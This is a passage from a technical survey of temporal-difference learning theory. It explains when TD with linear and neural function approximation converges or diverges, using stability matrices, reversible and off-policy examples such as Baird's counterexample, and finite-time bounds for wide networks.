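At r = 0, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and the error in the second direction decays very slowly. At r = 0.4, they are about 0.80 and 0.21, so the slowest decay is 21 times faster. From about r = 0.5, both eigenvalues have real part 0.505, and more rotation only adds oscillation, which limits the step size. Schnell and colleagues prove that if the symmetric part is positive definite, adding a skew part never lowers the smallest real part of the eigenvalues. Rotation helps most when the problem is badly conditioned.

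The theorem compares TD with gradient descent on the symmetric part of TD's own matrix, which generally differs from the matrix for residual minimisation. The argument that the theorem applies whenever TD converges also has a gap. It relies on inferring a positive definite symmetric part from eigenvalues with positive real parts, and the two-state table is a counterexample. Its matrix, ½[[1, −0.9], [0, 0.1]], has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.05, but its symmetric part, ½[[1, −0.45], [−0.45, 0.1]], has a negative determinant and so a negative eigenvalue. The theorem therefore explains TD's speed on only some of the problems where TD converges.

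Schnell and colleagues also combined the two methods. For each parameter, their update takes its sign from residual minimisation and its size from TD. They prove that it converges in two dimensions. On a two-parameter version of the two-state chain, TD diverged and the combined method was much faster than residual minimisation. On a 10 × 10 grid with 100 parameters, TD diverged again, and the combined method converged but was hardly faster than residual minimisation.

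### The exception: reversible chains

Some Markov chains do give TD an objective. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, every transition happens as often as its reverse:

μ(s) P(s′ | s) = μ(s′) P(s | s′),

where μ is the stationary distribution. A random walk on an undirected graph has this property. With on-policy data D contains the weights μ(s), and the condition makes A symmetric.

Ollivier proved that on-policy TD then follows, on average, half the negative gradient of

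γ · ½ Σ μ(s) P(s′ | s) (e(s′) − e(s))² + (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) e(s)².

The first sum, over pairs of states, measures how much the error changes from one state to the next. The second is the true value error. With γ near 1, the first sum dominates, so TD mainly learns the differences between neighbouring states. Computing this objective requires knowing V, but TD estimates its gradient from ordinary transitions.

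The proof compares the terms that link neighbouring states. For a transition from s to s′, the TD update contains ∇f(s) e(s′), while the gradient of the objective also contains ∇f(s′) e(s). In a reversible chain, the transitions s → s′ and s′ → s are equally common, so the two terms have the same average, and TD in effect counts the first twice instead of including the second.

The argument doesn't assume linearity, so it also applies to neural networks. Brandfonbrener and Bruna illustrate this with a nonlinear model whose predictions lie on a spiral. With this model, TD diverges on a non-reversible chain of three states, even on-policy, but converges to a local optimum on a reversible chain.

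For an overparametrised network, step 2 of the supervised proof now works with A in place of D. The objective eᵀAe falls at the rate 2(Ae)ᵀK(Ae), where K is the tangent kernel. If every state has positive weight and the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above a positive constant, the error decays exponentially to zero.

However, Ollivier calls reversibility quite restrictive, because every move must be possible in reverse and because the condition depends on the environment as well as the policy. It mainly suits navigation problems, in which the agent chooses its next location directly. For non-reversible chains, correcting the TD update would require sampling the transitions that lead into a state, along with their rewards.

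Off-policy sampling can also make A asymmetric, even when the chain is reversible. For linear models, *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that TD(0) still converges if the evaluated and sampling policies both give reversible chains with the same structure and the discount factor meets a further condition.

### Chains that are nearly reversible

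Brandfonbrener and Bruna relax the condition by trading reversibility against the conditioning of the network. Write A = S + R, where S is the symmetric part and R the skew part. With on-policy data S is positive definite, so eᵀSe is a usable measure of error. Half of it falls at the rate (Se)ᵀK(Ae), which equals

½ [ (Se)ᵀK(Se) + (Ae)ᵀK(Ae) − (Re)ᵀK(Re) ].

Only the last term is harmful. The first two are at least the smallest eigenvalue of K times ‖Se‖² + ‖Ae‖², and the last is at most the largest eigenvalue times ‖Re‖². Brandfonbrener and Bruna define the reversibility coefficient ρ as the smallest possible value of

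(‖Sv‖² + ‖Av‖²) / ‖Rv‖²

over nonzero vectors v. If the condition number of K is below ρ at every parameter setting, the error always falls, and the predictions converge to the true values from any start. The network needs at least as many parameters as there are states, because otherwise the condition number is infinite.

The result allows the kernel to change during training, but its condition is hard to meet. With three states in a circle and γ = 0.9, ρ is about 174 if the agent moves clockwise 60% of the time and anticlockwise otherwise. If it always moves clockwise, ρ drops to 7.9, and on a one-way circle of 100 states it is only about 1.5. If two inputs are 10° apart, the initial kernel of the wide two-layer ReLU network from the supervised proof has a condition number of at least 28, so the theorem can't cover that network on either one-way circle. TD may still converge there, since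 the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Longer returns make the condition easier to meet. A k-step method adds up k observed rewards before it bootstraps, and Brandfonbrener and Bruna show that the allowed condition number grows exponentially with k. As k goes to infinity, the method no longer bootstraps, and its update is the gradient of the true value error.

In *Gradient Flow Approximations in Temporal Difference Learning*, Neshaei Moghaddam and Gharesifard write TD as a gradient flow plus a skew term of size h, and look for a change of coordinates that shrinks that term to order h². For linear models this is usually possible. In one illustrative calculation, it raises the largest h that their stability analysis allows from 0.1 to about 0.22. For nonlinear models, the change of coordinates has to solve a system of partial differential equations that generally has no solution,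 although they construct a two-parameter example where one exists. Even where the method works, it only guarantees that training ends up near the solution.

### Convergence without an objective

For linear models with on-policy data, TD converges without any of this. Liu and Olshevsky show in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) that proofs for gradient descent apply almost word for word in this setting. If x is the vector from the TD fixed point to the current parameters, the skew-symmetric part of the update matrix contributes nothing to the change in ‖x‖², because xᵀRx = 0 for every skew-symmetric matrix R. The distance to the fixed point therefore falls as fast as under the symmetric part alone, which gives a true gradient.

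In the two-state chain with both states sampled equally often, whether the TD update has an objective does not determine whether it converges. With a table, the update fails the symmetry test, so it is not gradient descent on any function. Starting from predictions of 10 and 20, the squared error rises from 500 to about 536 before both predictions decay to 0. With the one-parameter model, the update passes the test because a matrix with a single entry is always symmetric. But the update is gradient descent on −0.1w², which has no minimum, so w grows without limit. A convergence proof for TD therefore has to show directly that the update shrinks the error in the long run.

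## Checking that the update is stable

In supervised regression, the errors obey de/dt = −KDe, where K is the tangent kernel and D is the diagonal matrix of sampling weights. TD errors obey a similar equation with one extra factor, which can make the errors grow instead of decay.

### The stability matrix

As before, the average TD update is dθ/dt = −JᵀD(I − γP)e, where e = f − V is the error relative to the true values, P contains the transition probabilities and the rows of J are the gradients of the predictions. The factor I − γP comes from the Bellman equation: substituting r = V − γPV into the average TD errors r + γPf − f gives −(I − γP)e. The predictions change at the rate J dθ/dt, the true values stay fixed, and JJᵀ = K. Therefore

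de/dt = −K D (I − γP) e.

This holds at any width. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derived the version for single steps of Q-learning and matched its factors to the deadly triad. K comes from function approximation, D from the choice of data, and the remaining factor from bootstrapping.

The stability matrix is M = KD(I − γP). If K is constant, the error decays from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of M have positive real parts. An eigenvalue a + bi gives a component of the error whose size changes like e^(−at) and which oscillates if b is not zero. In regression, M = KD, which meets this condition whenever K is positive definite and every weight is positive. With the factor I − γP, M can fail to meet it even when the model can fit every state exactly.

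### Why on-policy data work

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proved that linear TD learning converges with on-policy data. The core of the proof is that vᵀAv > 0 for every nonzero vector v, where A = D(I − γP). Equivalently, the symmetric part of A is positive definite. Let μ be the stationary distribution, with μ(s) > 0 for every state, and define ‖v‖²_μ = Σ μ(s)v(s)².

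1. Each entry of Pv is an average of v over next states. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so ‖Pv‖²_μ ≤ Σ μ(s)P(s′ | s)v(s′)², summing over s and s′.
2. In the stationary distribution, Σ μ(s)P(s′ | s) over s equals μ(s′). The right-hand side is therefore ‖v‖²_μ, so P never makes a vector longer in this norm.
3. With on-policy data, D contains the weights μ(s). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives vᵀDPv ≤ ‖v‖_μ ‖Pv‖_μ ≤ ‖v‖²_μ, and so vᵀAv ≥ (1 − γ)‖v‖²_μ.

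*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) uses a test that is easier to apply by hand. The off-diagonal entries of A are never positive, so its symmetric part is positive definite if every row sum is positive and no column sum is negative. Each row sum is 1 − γ times the state's sampling weight. Each column sum is the state's sampling weight minus γ times the fraction of sampled transitions into it. On-policy, that fraction equals the sampling weight, so the column sum is also 1 − γ times the weight. Off-policy, the column sum is negative for a state that appears often as a next state but receives few updates.

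Sutton and colleagues also explain this intuitively. A high prediction for the next state raises the prediction for the current one. In on-policy training, the agent must later leave that next state, and if the predicted reward doesn't arrive, the update there lowers the prediction again. Off-policy data can leave out most of these corrections.

A small mismatch between the sampling weights d(s) and the stationary distribution μ(s) is harmless. Let C be the largest ratio d(s)/μ(s) multiplied by the largest ratio μ(s)/d(s). The same three steps show that A still has a positive definite symmetric part if C < 1/γ². But 1/γ² is only 1.23 at γ = 0.9 and 1.02 at γ = 0.99. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved that for any sampling distribution over two or more states, there is a Markov chain and a linear model with a single feature for which TD learning diverges.

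### The certificate now contains the kernel

A convergence proof also needs a quantity that falls throughout training. For a constant, positive definite K, this is L = eᵀK⁻¹e. Its rate of change is

dL/dt = −2eᵀK⁻¹KAe = −2eᵀAe ≤ −2(1 − γ)‖e‖²_μ.

The kernel cancels in the time derivative of L. If λ is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue and μ_min is the smallest stationary probability of any state, L decays at least as fast as exp(−2(1 − γ)μ_min λt). An overparametrised linear model trained on-policy therefore converges to the true value of every state.

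The ordinary squared error can't generally be used to show stability here, because it changes at the rate −2eᵀKAe, which can be positive even when K and the symmetric part of A are both positive definite.

If the kernel moves, K⁻¹ also changes, and

dL/dt = −2eᵀAe − eᵀK⁻¹(dK/dt)K⁻¹e.

The second term is positive when the kernel shrinks in the direction K⁻¹e, and it can outweigh the first. This problem does not arise in regression because the certificate there, the weighted squared error, does not contain K.

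Achiam and colleagues prove that a sequence of different updates converges to a common fixed point if, from some step on, every update is a contraction in the same norm. On-policy TD learning with a fixed kernel K shrinks the error in the norm given by K⁻¹, so two kernels generally give two different norms. Convergence under each kernel alone therefore does not guarantee convergence when training passes from one to the other.

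Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, handle this by using the inverse of the initial kernel throughout. Their proof for overparametrised models keeps the relative change in the kernel below (1 − γ)/4, which is 2.5% at γ = 0.9 and 0.25% at γ = 0.99. Du and colleagues' proof for supervised learning only needs the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay above half of its limiting value. TD learning therefore needs tighter control of how far the parameters move, increasingly so as γ approaches 1.

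### The two-state chain off-policy

The two-parameter model from the supervised example predicts w for state 1 and 2w + u for state 2. Its kernel is K = [[1, 2], [2, 5]], which is constant and positive definite. We now train it with TD learning on the chain, with γ = 0.9 and half the updates on each state. Sutton and colleagues describe a case where this weighting arises because the agent gathering the data moves left or right with equal probability, while the policy being evaluated always moves right.

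The two matrices are

A = [[0.5, −0.45], [0, 0.05]] and M = KA = [[0.5, −0.35], [1, −0.65]].

The second column of A sums to −0.4, which is a warning sign. The eigenvalues of M are about −0.075 ± 0.139i, and their negative real part means that the error grows, doubling about every 9 units of time while oscillating with a period of about 45. The table starts from w = 10 and u = 0, and its last column comes from training the same model on fixed labels of 0.

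| Time | Error, state 1 | Error, state 2 | Squared error, TD | Squared error, fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 12 | 23 | 670 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 22 | 30 | 1,400 | 0.45 |
| 20 | −28 | −67 | 5,300 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 571 | 950 | 1.2 million | 0.0005 |

At the start, both targets are 18, so the TD errors are +8 for state 1 and −2 for state 2. The extra parameter u falls at rate 1, which lowers the prediction for state 2, as it should. But the shared parameter w rises at rate 2, which raises the same prediction at rate 4, so the prediction rises overall.

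If a fraction p of the updates fall on state 1, the determinant of M is 0.1p(1 − p), which is positive for any mixture of the two states. The update is then stable if the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.5 − 1.3p, is also positive, which requires p to be below 5/13, or about 38%. The limit was one third for the model with only w, so adding the second parameter hardly extends the range of data on which TD learning converges, even though it makes a perfect fit possible. At p = 0, the prediction for state 2 converges, but nothing corrects the prediction for state 1.

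The limit also depends on the scale of the features. Let the model predict w and 2w + cu for a fixed c. Every nonzero c gives the same set of possible value functions, but the limit on p becomes (4 + c²)/(12 + c²). It rises from 38% at c = 1 to 62% at c = 3, so tripling the feature for u makes training with equal weights stable. *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Bellemare, 2020) makes this point for linear models in general. The best achievable accuracy depends only on which functions the features can represent, but the stability of TD learning also depends on how the parameters describe those functions.

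For p below about 33.1%, A has a positive definite symmetric part, and every constant positive definite kernel is stable. Above that, some vector v has vᵀAv < 0. The kernel vvᵀ plus a tiny multiple of the identity is positive definite, but its stability matrix has a negative eigenvalue close to vᵀAv. The same construction works on any chain where the data give vᵀAv < 0 for some v, so in every such case there is an overparametrised linear model on which TD learning diverges.

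One repair is to change the weights. Emphatic TD, which Sutton and colleagues introduced, replaces the sampling weights d with

d + γPᵀd + γ²(Pᵀ)²d + …

Each state's new weight is the expected number of visits the evaluated policy would make to it from a sampled starting state, with later visits discounted. With these weights, the column sums of A equal the original sampling weights, which are positive, so the update is stable for every constant positive definite kernel. On the equally sampled chain the new weights are 0.5 and 9.5, which leaves state 1 with 5% of the total. However, the learner has to estimate the weights from products of ratios between the two policies' action probabilities, which can vary widely. The guarantee also covers only linear models. Delaying the targets is another repair, but it requires a different stability analysis.

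### Baird's counterexample

Baird's example has the same mechanism with more states. In the version that Sutton and Barto present, the evaluated policy always moves to state 7, the learner updates all seven states equally often, and γ = 0.99. The model has eight weights and predicts 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of states 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₈ for state 7. Every target depends on the prediction for state 7. When that prediction is too high, the updates at the other six states all raise w₈, which raises the prediction for state 7 by twice the increase in w₈.

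The kernel has eigenvalues 13, 4 (five times) and 2. It is positive definite with a condition number of only 6.5, so supervised regression with these features would converge quickly. The stability matrix, however, has two negative eigenvalues, about −0.24 and −0.02. The error along the eigenvector for −0.24 doubles about every 3 units of time. If states 1 to 6 are still updated equally often, TD learning is stable only when state 7 receives more than about 86% of all updates.

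There are eight weights but only seven states, so moving the weights in one direction changes no prediction. That direction adds 2 to w₈, subtracts 1 from each of w₁ to w₆ and subtracts 4 from w₇. Every gradient is perpendicular to it, so TD learning never moves along it. The extra weight increases the number of correct solutions but does not affect whether training approaches any of them. In general, extra parameters affect the predictions only through K.

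A table can represent the same value functions, and TD learning with a table is stable on the same data. The table's kernel is the identity, so M equals A, which has positive eigenvalues 1/7 and 0.01/7. Ghosh and Bellemare therefore attribute the divergence to the parametrisation.

### A nonlinear model that diverges on-policy

None of these examples would diverge with on-policy data and a constant kernel. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that a moving kernel can cause divergence even when the data is on-policy. Their chain has three states in a circle. At each step the agent stays or moves to the next state, each with probability ½. All rewards are 0, γ is 0.9, and in the long run the agent visits all three states equally often.

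The model has one parameter, θ. Its three predictions always add up to 0, so they correspond to a point on a plane, with the correct values at the origin. As θ increases, this point spirals slowly outward around the origin.

On this plane, multiplying by P halves the length of a vector and turns it by 60°. If f is the current prediction vector, the target is γPf, which has 0.45 times the length of f and lies 60° further round. The model can move only along the spiral, almost at right angles to f, so it cannot move straight towards the target. In the direction of the spiral, the target lies ahead by 0.45 × sin 60° ≈ 0.39 times the length of f. TD learning therefore increases θ, which moves the predictions further out. This happens at every point on the spiral, so both θ and the predictions grow without limit. The predictions would move inwards only if the spiral went outwards more than half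 as fast as it went sideways.

If the gradient stayed fixed at its current value, the model would be linear and the on-policy theorem would guarantee convergence. TD learning diverges because the gradient turns as θ changes. Agazzi and Lu tested this by shifting the problem so that the model's initial prediction was 0, then multiplying the model's output by 100. This makes the spiral nearly straight over the distance that training covers. TD learning diverged without the scaling and converged with it, though only to a local fixed point, since a single parameter cannot fit three arbitrary values. Gradient-TD methods also avoid the divergence. In *Convergent Temporal-Difference Learning with Arbitrary Smooth Function Approximation*, Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues ran two of them on the original spiral, and both converged to the correct values.

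Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their model somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could diverge in the same way. The model is also far from overparametrised, with one parameter for three states. Brandfonbrener and Bruna extended the construction to larger models. For any on-policy chain whose matrix A has a non-real eigenvalue, they built a model that diverges from every initial parameter setting. It can have any number of parameters, and its kernel can have any rank up to one less than the number of states. Adding parameters therefore doesn't rule out divergence as long as the kernel stays singular, but the construction doesn't cover kernels of full rank.

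### Certificates that allow the kernel to move

Brandfonbrener and Bruna's reversibility condition guarantees on-policy convergence if the kernel K has full rank and its condition number stays below the reversibility coefficient ρ. K can change during training within that limit, because the quantity they use to prove convergence, the error weighted by the symmetric part of A, does not depend on K. The guarantee does not cover the spiral, whose three-state chain has a ρ of about 8.9, because the spiral's kernel has rank one and therefore an infinite condition number.

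If the agent visits all states equally often, Brandfonbrener and Bruna's bound for k-step returns allows condition numbers up to

((1 − γᵏ) / (γλ₂)ᵏ)²,

where λ₂ is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of P. For the spiral's chain, λ₂ = ½, so the limit is about 490 at k = 5 and 3.7 million at k = 10. When they tried longer returns on the spiral itself, which lies outside the theorem, TD learning converged at k = 3. The geometry explains why: after three steps the target has turned by 180°, so it no longer pulls the predictions sideways.

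Achiam and colleagues give a condition that does not require on-policy data. For every state i, it demands

(1 + γ) Σ |Kᵢⱼ| dⱼ ≤ (1 − γ) Kᵢᵢ dᵢ, with the sum running over all other states j.

If the step size is also small enough, each update is a contraction in the largest error over all states. This norm does not depend on K either, so the kernel may change from step to step. Achiam and colleagues prove this for Q-learning, and the same argument covers the evaluation of a fixed policy. However, at γ = 0.99 and equal weights, the off-diagonal entries in a row can add up to at most 1/199 of the diagonal entry. An update at one state then hardly affects any other, so the model is almost a table. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive and doubt that it can explain why linear TD learning works in typical use.

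### What ReLU networks rule out

Brandfonbrener and Bruna obtain an on-policy guarantee for homogeneous models without any condition on the kernel. A model is homogeneous of degree h if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by cʰ. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property at any depth, and h is the number of layers if training changes all of them.

In such a model, Euler's theorem gives Jθ = hf, which links the length of the parameter vector to the predictions:

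d‖θ‖²/dt = −2h fᵀA(f − V).

By the on-policy proof, fᵀAf is at least (1 − γ)‖f‖²_μ. By the Bellman equation, AV = Dr, so fᵀAV is at most ‖f‖_μ ‖r‖_μ. The parameters therefore shrink whenever

‖f‖_μ > ‖r‖_μ / (1 − γ).

If the predictions stayed above this bound by some fixed margin forever, ‖θ‖² would fall at least at a fixed rate and reach zero in finite time. The predictions would then also be zero, which contradicts the assumption that they stay above the bound. So the predictions must keep returning to the bound or arbitrarily close to it. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is at most 10.

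This rules out the unlimited growth in predictions seen on the spiral. A homogeneous model can always shrink its predictions by scaling down its weights, whereas a model restricted to the spiral has almost no way to move its predictions towards the origin. The guarantee holds for any width and any initial weights.

This guarantee is still much weaker than convergence. The predictions may oscillate forever, and the theorem doesn't limit how large they become between returns. Brandfonbrener and Bruna bound these excursions by also assuming that large parameters always produce large predictions. Multilayer networks violate this assumption, because if the output weights are all zero, the predictions are zero however large the other weights are.

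The bound alone is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a network that predicts 0 everywhere satisfies it. To get a better guarantee, Brandfonbrener and Bruna add a linear model to the network's output and train both together. The error of the combined predictions then keeps returning to at most 2/(1 − γ) times the error of the best linear fit, or arbitrarily close to that level. At γ = 0.9 this factor is 20, compared with 10 in the standard bound for linear TD learning alone. The combined model therefore has a weaker worst-case guarantee than its linear part alone, even though it can represent every value function the linear part can.

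## Bounding how far the network moves

On-policy TD learning converges when the tangent kernel is constant, but the spiral example shows that it can diverge when the kernel changes. The kernel of a very wide network barely changes as long as the weights stay near their initial values. In supervised regression, the falling loss keeps them there. TD learning has no such loss, so a convergence proof has to bound how far the weights move in some other way.

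The most direct way to bound how far the network moves is to pull the weights back whenever they stray too far from their initial values. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019) added this step to TD learning in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, and proved the first explicit convergence rate for TD learning with a wide network.

### TD learning inside a ball

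The network is the two-layer ReLU network from the supervised proof, with m hidden neurons and fixed random signs aᵣ. Its input x is a unit vector that encodes a state and an action, and its output f(x; W) estimates the action value Q(x). Here W stands for all the trained weight vectors wᵣ. Each step of the algorithm has four parts.

1. Draw a transition from x to x′ with reward r, independently of all earlier ones, with x from the policy's stationary distribution.
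2. Make an ordinary TD update.
3. If W is now more than a distance B from its starting point W(0), move it to the nearest point within that distance. This is the projection.
4. Add W to a running average, W̄. The trained network uses W̄ as its weights.

Projection stops the weights from growing without limit, but it doesn't make the predictions right. In the two-state chain with predictions w and 2w and equal sampling, suppose w starts at 10 and may move by at most 20. TD learning pushes w up to 30, where projection holds it, although the correct value, 0, is also within reach. The proof therefore has to show that on-policy training reaches a useful solution inside the ball.

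### Why the update points the right way

The proof starts from a simpler model, which freezes the set of neurons that are active on each input at the start of training:

f₀(x; W) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ 1[wᵣ(0) · x > 0] wᵣ · x.

The bracket equals 1 if neuron r was initially active on x and 0 otherwise. This model is the network's linearisation at W(0).

Next, the proof identifies the function that training should converge to. Let F be the set of functions f₀(·; W) with W in the ball. Consider the map that applies the Bellman operator to a function in F, then replaces the result with the nearest function in F. With distances weighted by the stationary distribution, the Bellman operator multiplies them by at most γ, and the replacement never increases them because F is convex. The map is therefore a contraction and has exactly one fixed point, f₀(·; W*). Its distance from the true value function Q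 is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the distance from Q to F, so if F contains Q, the fixed point is Q.

The on-policy contraction now does the work that the falling loss did in regression. Let u(x) = f₀(x; W) − f₀(x; W*) be the remaining error of the linear model. The inner product of its average TD update with the direction W* − W is at least

E[u(x)²] − γE[u(x)u(x′)] ≥ (1 − γ)E[u(x)²].

As in the on-policy proof for linear models, the inequality holds because x and x′ have the same distribution.

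With step size α, each average update of the linear model reduces the squared distance ‖W − W*‖² by at least

(2α(1 − γ) − 8α²) E[u(x)²].

This is closely related to the certificate eᵀK⁻¹e, which for an overparametrised linear model is the squared distance from the current parameters to the nearest perfect fit. Working with the parameters directly avoids inverting the kernel, so the proof doesn't need the kernel to be positive definite. It can therefore cover infinitely many states, for which the kernel of a finite network is always singular.

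### What the approximation costs

The real network isn't linear, so the proof also has to bound the difference between f and f₀ inside the ball. Only neurons that have switched between active and inactive contribute. Neuron r can switch on x only if |wᵣ(0) · x| is at most the distance wᵣ has moved, and it then changes the output by at most 2/√m times that distance. The squared distances of all neurons add up to at most B², so a typical neuron moves no further than about B/√m. The expected fraction of switched neurons is then at most cB/√m for some constant c, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

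E[(f − f₀)²] ≤ 4B² · cB/√m = 4cB³/√m.

By the same count, the real and linearised updates differ by an amount of order B^(3/2)/m^(1/4). Since W and W* are at most 2B apart, this difference can undo progress of order αB^(5/2)/m^(1/4) in each step.

The bound on switching assumes that the probability of x lying within a distance τ of any plane through the origin is at most proportional to τ. No finite state space satisfies this, because each state lies exactly on some plane through the origin. The two-layer theorem therefore covers suitable continuous state spaces but not the two-state chain. Cai and colleagues drop the assumption in their extension to deeper networks.

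The last step adds up the progress over T updates. The distances cancel in pairs and leave at most the initial squared distance, B². With α = (1 − γ)/8, the average of E[u(x)²] over training is therefore at most 8B²/((1 − γ)²T), plus the approximation errors. This leaves open the possibility that the final weights are worse than average. Averaging the weights gets round the problem: f₀ is linear in W and squaring is convex, so the error at W̄ is no larger than the average error. Going back from f₀ to the real network doubles the first term:

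E[(f(x; W̄) − f₀(x; W*))²] ≤ 16B²/((1 − γ)²T) + O(B³/m^(1/2) + B^(5/2)/m^(1/4)).

This bound applies to average updates. When each update uses one random transition, the step size must shrink like 1/√T to average out the noise, and the first term falls like 1/√T instead of 1/T. That term's constant is at least 16B²/(1 − γ)², which is 1,600B² at γ = 0.9 and 160,000B² at γ = 0.99.

For H trained layers, the width term becomes B^(8/3)H⁸/m^(1/6), up to logarithms. Doubling the depth multiplies this term by 256, and offsetting that with width alone would take 256⁶, or about 280 trillion, times as many neurons. The number is this large because the technique is loose, and it isn't evidence that deep networks are that much harder to train.

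### Doing without the projection

Agazzi and Lu do without projection by multiplying the model's output by a large factor, which makes training lazy. As in supervised regression, the error then decays before the parameters can move far enough to change the kernel much. The factor has to grow like 1/(1 − γ)², so going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100, before allowing for the larger values that come with a larger γ.

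The argument requires a positive definite kernel, so the network must have at least one parameter per state. Agazzi and Lu admit that this is unrealistic for applications such as AlphaGo. With fewer parameters, they still prove exponential convergence, but only to a local fixed point. For one-step TD, the error at that point is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best linearised fit, plus a term that vanishes as the scaling factor grows.

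Semih Cayci and colleagues, in *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning*, object that a network with more neurons than there are states defeats its purpose, since a table would do the job. They assume instead that the true value function has the form

V(x) = E[v(w) · x 1[w · x ≥ 0]],

where w is a random initial weight vector and v(w) has length at most ν. A wide network can then represent V approximately if each neuron moves by at most ν/√m. Their initialisation pairs up neurons so that all initial predictions are exactly 0.

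Their first theorem replaces the projection with early stopping. Until some neuron has moved further than a set limit, the linearisation is accurate, and the distance argument bounds the total prediction error so far. This bound limits the average drift of each neuron, and a concentration inequality limits the random part of its movement. Together they show that, with high probability, no neuron reaches the limit before training is due to stop. The guarantee ends at that point, and extending it to longer training requires a wider network.

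The second theorem restores projection but applies it to each neuron separately, keeping each within R/√m of its starting point. The network can then be far narrower, because no neuron moves far, whereas a single ball for all the weights would let a few neurons move a long way. Together, the m neurons can still move a distance R. Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky (2023), in *On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, criticise the radius for shrinking as the network widens, but only the limit per neuron shrinks, not this total.

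TD learning with linear models no longer needs the projection. *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that a weighted average of the iterates converges at a rate of about 1/√T without it. The error measure is the potential from Liu and Olshevsky's gradient-splitting argument, which keeps the bound useful even as γ approaches 1.

### Deeper networks and faster rates

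Tian and colleagues treat networks of any depth with smooth activations, so their analysis excludes ReLU. They measure error with Ollivier's objective for reversible chains, but instead of requiring the chain to be reversible, they show that a wide network approximately follows the gradient splitting that Liu and Olshevsky found for linear models.

Their bound compares the trained network directly with the best network in the ball, without an intermediate linearised model. The proof still relies on near-linearity, because it uses second derivatives of order 1/√m, which keep the network within that order of its linearisation over a ball of fixed radius. The bound also tightens only slowly as the best network improves. If the best network's largest error is ε, the bound on the trained network's squared error is of order ε, so a best error of 0.01 allows a typical error of order 0.1.

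Ke, Wen and Zhang (2024) prove a faster rate in *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks*. In an overparametrised network, many directions in parameter space change no prediction of the linearised model. Earlier proofs used the distance from the weights to one fixed solution W*, which includes a component along these irrelevant directions that training never reduces. Ke and colleagues instead compare the weights at each step with a solution that matches those weights in all irrelevant directions. The distance in the remaining directions shrinks by a definite factor per step, so the squared error falls like 1/T, and the last iterate converges without averaging.

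The definite factor comes from assuming that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ, the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ at initialisation, stays above some λ > 0 however wide the network becomes. The step size also depends on λ. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to the average squared length of the gradient, which doesn't grow with the width, so if there are n state–action pairs and n nonzero eigenvalues, the smallest is at most of order 1/n. Since the error bound contains 1/λ², the number of samples it requires grows at least like n². With infinitely many states, the number of nonzero eigenvalues normally grows with the width and the smallest tends to zero, which violates the assumption.

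The table compares the results for a root-mean-square error of ε beyond the approximation error, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ke and colleagues state their results in terms of the squared error, so the exponents in their paper are half those in the table.

| Theorem | Hidden layers | Width | Samples | Sampling | Projection | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agazzi and Lu | any smooth model | at least one parameter per state | exponential decay in time | average update | none | last iterate |
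| Cai and colleagues | one (more in an extension) | ε⁻⁸ | ε⁻⁴ | independent (consecutive in an extension) | one ball | average weights |
| Cayci and colleagues, early stopping | one | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ | independent | none | average weights |
| Cayci and colleagues, limit per neuron | one | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | independent | one ball per neuron | average weights |
| Tian and colleagues | any number | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁴ | independent or consecutive | one ball | a randomly chosen iterate |
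| Ke and colleagues | any number | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻² | consecutive | one ball | last iterate |

Halving the error takes 256 times the width under Cai and colleagues' bound, but only four times under the limit per neuron.

### Learning from consecutive states

An agent that learns while it acts sees consecutive states, and each one depends on the one before. The current weights W(t) already reflect the last few states, and so does the current transition. Given W(t), the expected update therefore differs from the average update under the stationary distribution. If g(t) is the update direction from the current transition and ḡ is the stationary average, the distance argument picks up an extra term,

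2αE[(g(t) − ḡ(W(t))) · (W(t) − W*)],

which is zero for independent samples. Proofs bound it by looking back τ steps.

1. Suppose the chain forgets its past geometrically: after k steps, the distribution of its state is within Cρᵏ of the stationary distribution, wherever it started. The weights W(t − τ) don't depend on anything that happened in the last τ steps. Given those weights, the current state is almost a fresh draw, so with W(t − τ) in place of W(t), the expectation is of order ρ^τ.
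2. The weights have since moved by at most τα times the largest possible update. Going back to W(t) therefore changes the expectation by something of order τα.
3. Choose τ so that ρ^τ is about α. The expectation is then of order α log(1/α)/(1 − ρ).

With α = 1/√T, correlation slows the rate only from 1/√T to about log T/√T, but the factor 1/(1 − ρ) can be large. For a million updates and C = 1, the proof needs a lookback of 66 steps if ρ = 0.9 and 688 if ρ = 0.99. Projection also helps here because it bounds the predictions and so limits the size of each update.

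Tian and colleagues note that every finite Markov chain mixes geometrically if it is irreducible (every state can reach every other) and aperiodic. With infinitely many states, mixing can be slower. Sridhar and Johansen (2025), in *TD(0) Learning converges for Polynomial mixing and non-linear functions*, assume only that correlations fall as a power of the time gap. They state that the last iterate converges for linear and nonlinear models, without projection and with step sizes that don't depend on the problem.

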